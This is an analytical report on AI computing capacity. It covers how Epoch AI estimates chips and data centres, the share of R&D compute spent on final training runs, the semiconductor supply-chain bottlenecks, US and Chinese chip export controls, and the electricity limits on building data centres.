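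Chips that companies design for their own use are harder to count, because there may be no sales revenue to work from. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer generations of its TPU chips faster than Epoch had assumed. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 per cent, but their estimated computing capacity by 36 per cent. Two months later, Epoch cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after switching to volumes that Amazon had disclosed. *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an interval of about 1.5-fold either side of the middle value, but the earlier Trainium2 estimate was about 1.8 times the revised one. Epoch's revisions are public, but papers that used the February figure still contain the error.

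To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This conversion leaves out differences in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch counts chips once they are delivered, so its totals may include some that don't yet have a building or power. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

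### From cooling fans to computing power

Data centres are large and hot, and this makes them hard to hide. Epoch finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, in which it looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Local permits can add the number of planned buildings and the size of the generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres then estimates computing power in three steps:

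1. The type, number and size of the cooling units, including their fans, give the heat the site can remove.
2. That heat gives the electrical power available to the computers, after an allowance for other equipment.
3. Dividing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. Its estimates are usually less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but it had tuned its model partly on those same comparisons. Epoch expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4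 of the true value.

The larger mistakes come from misreading an image. Epoch first estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would use 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans.

In the third step, Epoch usually infers the type of chip from its own estimates of which company owns which chips, because a satellite can't see inside a data centre. If those estimates are wrong, the data-centre figures will be wrong too, even though the two datasets may still agree with each other. Epoch also uses its chip sales data to judge how much its data-centre database has missed. In late 2026 it estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval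 from 30 to 79. The database lists 96 sites, and many smaller ones presumably make up much of the rest.

Locating a data center doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Uncertainty about who uses the chips also affects estimates of company totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's disclosure of its total electrical capacity helped with this estimate. The middle estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million, but the interval is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The two intervals overlap, so outsiders can't say with confidence which of the two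 had more.

### How much research compute goes into the final run?

Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), unreleased models and other research.

Epoch took the total from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knew how it separated "training" from "research", Epoch combined them. It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for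 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With every number at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, so the exact share is uncertain, but final runs were very probably a minority of the spending.

This affects Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, which uses research compute equal to one third of training compute. Their ratio matches the $1 billion and $3 billion in the documents. If Epoch is right, most of the $3 billion also went to research, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs.

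Evidence from one company in one year is limited. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
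|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably a little lower. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

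All three shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting. If final runs use chips twice as efficiently, a 10 per cent share of spending becomes 18 per cent of operations, which is still a minority.

Training compute is therefore a poor measure of a company's effort. Kimi K2's final training run used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, running at a quarter of their peak speed. We can infer very little from that figure about what Moonshot AI spent on finding out how to train the model. Training compute can even fall while effort grows. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, yet Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing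 power quadrupled during 2025, the year it released both models.

Comparing a leader with a follower is harder still. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from others and skip many of the experiments, so two companies with equal training runs could have done very different amounts of research. If so, the follower should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open.

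### What companies have stopped publishing

All of these methods work better when companies disclose something, and companies seem to be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they publish the size of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics the 13 companies were most secretive about.

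The fall in the average overstates the change. The 2025 edition scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. It also used new indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, set a stricter standard for several of them. Individual companies' scores also fell, Meta's by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but the new indicators affect these comparisons too.

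Better evidence comes from facts that a company has stopped publishing. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model took 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. Outsiders could therefore check compute against electricity use for 2024 but not for 2025. If the 2024 run used H100s, the two figures and Epoch's allowances for servers and cooling imply a utilisation of 31 to 41 per cent, well within the normal range.

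Open models don't solve the problem either. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the average for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, was 30. When the developer of a closed model publishes no parameter counts, token counts or hardware details, outsiders have only benchmark scores and leaks. This is probably the case for most closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI counts a large model only if its developer has announced it and Epoch can estimate its training compute, so the count could fall if companies disclosed less, even while they trained more large models.

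New laws help less than one might expect. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and energy use, but regulators get this information on request, while the public gets a summary of the training data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers based on their training compute, but the information they must publish is mostly about safety. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly for disclosures about how people may use their models. So far, disclosures required by stock-exchange rules have revealed more about research compute. Denain and Wu call listing documents their best source and hope for more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public.

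### What national statistics can and cannot show

Government statisticians record much of the money spent on AI, but they don't label it as AI spending. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* that national accounts include AI inputs within software, computing equipment and data rather than as a separate entry. Cloud computing makes AI spending even harder to identify, because a company that buys a server makes an investment, whereas a company that rents the same server usually records a running cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the accounts attribute the chips to the companies that own them rather than the AI companies that use them.

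In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate US spending on AI compute by converting projections of electricity use into chip-hours and multiplying by rental prices. They estimate that spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Because they lack data on how companies use the compute, they assume that half goes to research and training and half to serving users. Reported figures for OpenAI fit that assumption in 2025 but not in 2024, when research took the larger share.

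Korinek and McKelvey find that the output of AI systems in use grew about 39-fold a year, while spending grew only 2.4-fold. The remaining factor of 16 comes from a price index for AI output of constant quality, which falls by 94 per cent a year. The index measures quality by benchmark performance, and they acknowledge that its relation to economic value is uncertain, so the spending figures seem the safer guide to inputs.

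A statistical office could ask the companies directly and promise to keep their answers confidential. But such offices normally withhold totals that would expose a single company's figures, and there are so few frontier developers that the office might have to withhold the total for research compute.

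## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and where is it short?

The few companies that train frontier models buy from even fewer suppliers. The supply chain for AI chips runs from the machines that print the circuits to the customers who rent the finished chips, and at some stages one to three companies do nearly all the work. The stages are complements, as processors and memory are of little use without each other. A shortage or a refusal to sell at one stage can therefore hold up the finished product.

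### From lithography machine to rented server

Chips are made on blank discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto the wafer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. They took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Some analysts think older methods could also produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

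Nvidia designs most AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom and MediaTek, and Amazon has its own design company, Annapurna. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of these designs. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, although Annapurna has recently secured more of it. AI developers are therefore competing with phone makers for wafers.

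An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of standard memory chips (DRAM) placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the processor and the stacks on a single base. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packages into servers, which cloud companies install and rent out.

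The table gives market shares for the stages with the fewest suppliers. The first three come from Sastry and colleagues and use old data, from between 2020 and 2023. The HBM shares are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and add up to 101 per cent, presumably because of rounding. The packaging share is a forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES, reported in UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

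| Stage | Suppliers and shares | Time to add capacity | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Decades to develop a rival machine | Netherlands |
| Design | Nvidia, over 90% of data-centre graphics chips | No factory needed | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres or below; Samsung, the rest | Three to five years for a factory | Taiwan; South Korea |
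| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Three to five years for a factory | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 85.8% of high-end AI chips (2027 forecast) | Seven to nine months or more for equipment | Taiwan |

Nvidia's 90 per cent share overstates its position in AI chips because the figure covers only graphics chips and excludes Google's TPUs. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek to need 393,000 wafers of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027, mainly because of demand from Google. That would be about 18 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS total.

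The last column of the table understates American influence. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The rule still applies worldwide for advanced computing chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and packages with Korean memory can therefore need an American licence to enter a data centre in Malaysia.

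### Memory, packaging or wafers?

Suppliers and analysts report shortages at three stages in late 2026, and the evidence is strongest for memory. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, cites figures from the market research firm TrendForce showing that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 per cent from the previous quarter, to $192.6 billion in July to September. American cloud companies ordered more server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply contracts.

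TrendForce expects contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise by another 15 to 20 per cent in the last quarter of the year. At that rate, prices would rise by 75 to 107 per cent over a year. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases, so buyers without a cap probably face steeper increases.

The evidence of a shortage in packaging is less dramatic. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, although TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Equipment that used to arrive in three to six months now reportedly takes up to eight. TSMC normally uses its size to bargain with equipment makers, but this year it reportedly accepted their existing prices. Testing the finished packages also limits supply, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the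 previous generation, and its next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

Wafers are also short. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and other AI chip companies couldn't get enough advanced wafers or packaging, and the September report said much the same. Tom's Hardware reports that advanced wafer prices will probably rise by 5 to 10 per cent in 2027, but some customers who want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25 per cent more. This premium is the more useful figure because it is closer to what one more wafer is worth to a buyer.

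Judged by price, memory is clearly in the shortest supply. But TSMC may be rationing its customers instead of charging what they would pay, in which case its prices would understate how scarce its capacity is. If HBM were much scarcer than packaging, TSMC's packaging lines would be idle, waiting for memory. Instead, they are so full that DIGITIMES expects packaging orders for some server processors to go to two other companies, ASE and Amkor. It expects combined demand for this kind of work at the two companies to rise 5.5-fold in 2027.

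Memory seems to be the scarcest part of a complete server, but TSMC's capacity probably limits the number of AI chips at least as much as HBM does. Memory makers have moved production to their most advanced lines, so older kinds of DRAM have run short too. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that sells the older kinds, increased its revenue by 60 per cent in a quarter.

The packaging shortage should ease first. Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's packaging capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar expectation. DIGITIMES puts average demand in 2027 at about 180,000 a month. If capacity rose steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it would average about 167,000, leaving TSMC only 8 per cent short. But customers may be ordering only what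 they expect to get, in which case true demand is higher.

New memory factories take much longer. SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, though he has an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts. The closest independent forecast is for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research expects flash supply to remain tight through 2027, with most new capacity arriving in 2029 or later. Some companies make both flash and HBM, so an HBM shortage lasting until 2029 seems plausible, but there is less support for it lasting through 2030.

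The shortage of advanced wafers could be harder to fix, because a processor factory takes as long to build as a memory factory and TSMC has fewer rivals than the memory makers do. By July, TSMC expected its expansion to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. If packaging capacity doubles in 2027 and wafer output doesn't keep up, the new packaging lines could sit idle.

### Who owns the chips already installed?

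Public estimates of ownership are imprecise. Bengio and colleagues estimate that one company may own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips, which could make it anything from a large competitor to a dominant one. Epoch AI's estimates are narrower, but they measure who uses the chips rather than who owns them, and developers such as OpenAI rent nearly all their hardware.

A chip's owner decides who may rent it, within the terms of existing contracts and the law. An AI developer that rents its chips can therefore have as much computing power as a cloud company but much less control over it. The government of the country where a chip is located also has some control, because it can inspect the building or cut off its power. For many of the chips that Chinese companies use, the owner, the user and the chip itself are spread across two or three countries. The Business Times' *US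 chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the American rule of November 2026 that restricts such rentals.

### What the United States allows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the restrictions for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, and for similar products. Officials used to refuse applications to export these chips by default, and now they consider each one separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the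 quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the country.

American approvals of chip sales to China turned out to predict deliveries poorly. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives figures from a congressional committee. The other two rows below come from Financial Express, which relies on Reuters.

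| Nvidia H200s and similar chips for China | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| American officials approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Several large internet companies obtained | About 10,000 each | Months before November 2026 |

The approvals include some AMD chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have given Chinese companies roughly half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the licensing records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

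Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, the average that Nvidia's figures imply for the wider Hopper generation, this would be about 96,000 chips. If those sales had included all 600,000, each chip would have cost only $4,000, which is hardly believable. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. Either way, the number of chips running in mainland China is probably far below the number approved.

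Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed this on 17 November without giving a reason. China had already refused most of the deliveries, according to a CSET researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Two days later, the United States closed much of a different route, renting chips' computing power. Its export rules had covered the sale of chips but generally not such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, had advised cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its authority. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to ensure that nobody can get around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

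Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it works on:

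$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ H100 chips}$$

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports TechCrunch's rounded figure for the threshold, 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could complete the computation for Kimi K2's final training run in a little under four months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest, would take them more than ten years. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips below the threshold to train a strong model, but not one of the largest.

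Splitting the work between buildings may not avoid the rule, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites.

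BIS also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. It has tightened checks on chip factories' customers who design advanced chips, to make it harder for a Chinese company to order restricted chips through an intermediary.

The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes this point and notes that the rule appears to expand the agency's authority. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

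The chip shortage could soften the rule's effect on sellers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Kress said it would cost nothing overall, because enough other customers were waiting. If she is right, the rule mostly changes who gets the chips and has little effect on how many are made.

### What China allows

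China also restricts purchases of American chips, mainly to encourage its technology companies to use domestic ones. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), it began allowing H200 imports in August 2026 through case-by-case licences. Each buyer had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Chinese companies may now be restricted by both governments, since a data centre that runs those chips for them abroad could need an American licence under the November rule.

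China can also withhold materials that chip makers and other manufacturers need. In 2024 it generally banned exports to the United States of some very hard materials and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are metals used in semiconductors and weapons. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users remained in force throughout.

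China's suspension of its wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, is due to end even sooner, on 10 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The suspension is part of a trade truce that China effectively extended by two months on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

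The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China allows exports of the minerals. Neither side seems to have kept to it fully. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected, and a week after the truce extension, the United States announced the rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but then extended the suspension on gallium and the other metals, and it had not retaliated through those metals by late November. The two presidents met on 19 November. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still listed the chip restrictions among the threats to the truce.

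These minerals are therefore a controlled input for American buyers, but not an obvious bottleneck while the suspensions last. Because the extensions are short, China can change that every couple of months. The damage from a renewed ban would depend on American stockpiles and other suppliers, so a baseline would need to record both alongside China's share of production.

### Is compute as easy to control as it looked in 2024?

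Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use compute to govern AI because large amounts of it are detectable, its holder can exclude others from using it, it is measurable, and a few companies control its supply. They rated compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any of them. Events since then support the argument more for some properties than for others.

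The largest data centres are the easiest to detect. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023, and Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can learn about such sites from satellite images. But 750 H100s need only about one megawatt, including their servers and cooling, so they could fit in an ordinary building or a corner of a large data centre with hundreds of other customers. BIS therefore has to rely on paperwork to enforce its rental rule. It expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Sastry and colleagues also note that finding a data centre doesn't show which models it runs.

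Smuggling is also hard to detect, because chips are small and valuable and can change hands several times before anyone installs them. The Institute for Progress forecast, in a necessarily rough estimate, that smuggled chips would provide 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If that is right, smuggling is a much smaller gap in the controls than legal renting was. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that a Singapore-based company is under scrutiny over suspected smuggling. Nvidia stopped selling to about half of its Asian buyers in July, according to Tom's Hardware, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

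Sastry and colleagues are right that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and that two users can't have the same processing time. Software and published ideas are much harder to withhold. But the rental market exposes a weakness in the claim about exclusion, because this power belongs first to the chip's holder, which may be a Malaysian data centre with a paying Chinese customer. A government has to make the holder use it. The November rule tries to do this by threatening to cut off future chip supplies to data centres that don't cooperate.

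Importing countries can also block chips. The United States was willing to sell China hundreds of thousands of H200s, but China kept most of them out. American export approvals were therefore a very poor measure of China's computing power, even though every chip could be counted and the government had a record of each approval.

A data centre's owner can count its chips exactly, but outsiders can make large errors, as Epoch AI's revision of its Trainium2 count showed. A rule based on peak speed, such as the rental threshold, treats some quite different chips as equal. The H100 and H200 have almost the same TPP, so they count equally towards the threshold, but the H200 has considerably more memory, which lets it serve some large models faster.

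The claim that supply is concentrated has held up best, at least outside China. TSMC still dominates fabrication and packaging, and three companies supply almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Market shares within HBM can change quickly, though. SK Hynix's share fell from 58 to 50 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026. Samsung was the only company to gain share in that time, according to *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026), which draws on Counterpoint Research figures. Both companies are Korean, so the shift barely changed which governments had jurisdiction.

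Packaging has more potential newcomers. DIGITIMES reports that Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging method for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and that Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the silicon bases for some of TSMC's packages in the United States, but doesn't expect to increase production until the first half of 2028. Few customers can do without TSMC for at least the next year.

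The controls have increased demand in China for local substitutes, a risk that Sastry and colleagues listed. James reported in August that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. When the United States announced the rental rule, shares in SMIC, a Chinese contract chip maker, rose as much as 9 per cent. The rise reflects what investors expected to happen to demand, but it is weak evidence of how many good chips SMIC can make without EUV machines.

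China has made much more progress in ordinary memory than in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind that AI chips need most. The Chinese company CXMT had 9 per cent of the world DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), and is aiming for 30 per cent by 2030. Yangtze Memory, also Chinese, already ranks third in the world in flash memory by volume. But the published HBM market shares leave no visible room for a Chinese supplier, and Counterpoint thinks CXMT's DRAM share could fall as the Korean companies start to supply the next generation of HBM.

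## Do electricity and money limit how much computing can be built?

AI chips need a building with power and cooling, and in the United States getting the power can take much longer than constructing the building. Money shortens some of these waits. The largest cloud companies have had plenty of it so far, but they now borrow far more than they used to.

### From empty land to a running data centre

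According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), even the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years.

A grid connection can take up to seven years in the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Turner & Townsend report finds power access threatens AI data centre construction*. If the existing lines can't carry the extra load, new ones are needed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, says building them takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

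The site also needs transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site's equipment can use. Generating power on site usually requires gas turbines. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's 2026 lead times for both.

| Step | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Construction, including cooling | Under two years for the largest sites |
| Grid connection | Up to seven years in the United States |
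| New transmission line, if needed | Four to eight years |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | About five years |

Most of these waits can overlap, so the opening date depends on the longest one. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity developers planned to build by 2030.

### From megawatts to chips

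Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves. The largest operating site in November was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

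Suppose every chip in Abilene is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and draws 1.8 kilowatts, a reasonable round figure that includes its share of the server. Then the site can run

$$\frac{824{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.8\ \text{kW per chip}} \approx 458{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

To account for cooling and other overheads, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. At 1.4, Abilene would need about 1,150 megawatts at its peak, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. An analyst who mistook the 824 megawatts of IT power for the site's total power would estimate only 327,000 chips.

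Epoch's usual margin of error for power is a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 330,000 to 640,000 chips. Oracle, which supplies the site, had confirmed only six of the eight buildings there, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Those six have 618 megawatts, enough for about 343,000 chips.

Even sites this large use a small share of the world's data-centre electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours. If New Carlisle ran at full power all year, it would use about 11 terawatt-hours, including overheads, or 2 per cent of the total.

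The IEA projects that data centres' total electricity use will reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of global demand, and that the part used by AI-focused data centres will triple. Tripling in five years is growth of about 25 per cent a year, half the 50 per cent recorded in 2025. The IEA barely changed its 2030 projection from the year before, even though it expected the largest technology companies' capital spending to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. It says faster growth is unlikely in the near term because of bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips.

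### Can developers buy their way round the grid?

Many data centre builders think power is now the binding constraint. In a survey that Digital Watch describes, 48 per cent of respondents named access to power as their top constraint. But the survey covered more than 20 countries, and people who build data centres see a delayed substation more directly than a shortage of memory chips.

The argument against electricity as a limit is that power costs little compared with the computers it runs. The IEA (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power station. On-site gas plants need 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Even if gas plants cost as much as nuclear ones, a plant with 70 per cent extra capacity would add only 17 to 34 per cent to the cost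 of the data centre. Gas plants normally cost much less, so the increase should be smaller.

Waiting for power is expensive too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends about 65 per cent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. At a total of $45,000 per kilowatt, that share comes to about $29,000 per kilowatt, so each year the equipment sits idle wastes about $4,900 per kilowatt. A developer whose chips have already arrived should therefore be willing to pay a lot to get power sooner.

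Flexible demand looks even cheaper. A data centre that shut down for 1 per cent of the year, about 88 hours, would waste only about $49 of equipment per kilowatt. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes how an AI campus could open before the local grid upgrade is finished by connecting in phases, storing power on site and cutting its load when necessary. The grid operator would have to agree. Solar power is less useful on its own. In 2025, Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* reported that batteries still couldn't store enough energy to run a data centre around the clock.

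The extra cost looks tolerable, but developers may not get the equipment in time. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and with a five-year wait, a turbine ordered now would arrive around 2031. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. Using satellite images, it found that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

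The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Some of that capacity would be spare, so it might supply 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. The world's data-centre electricity use is projected to grow by the equivalent of 53 gigawatts running continuously, so on-site gas could cover between a sixth and two-fifths of the growth. Developers who ordered turbines early can generate their own power instead of relying on the grid, but most others will have to wait for a grid connection or accept a flexible one.

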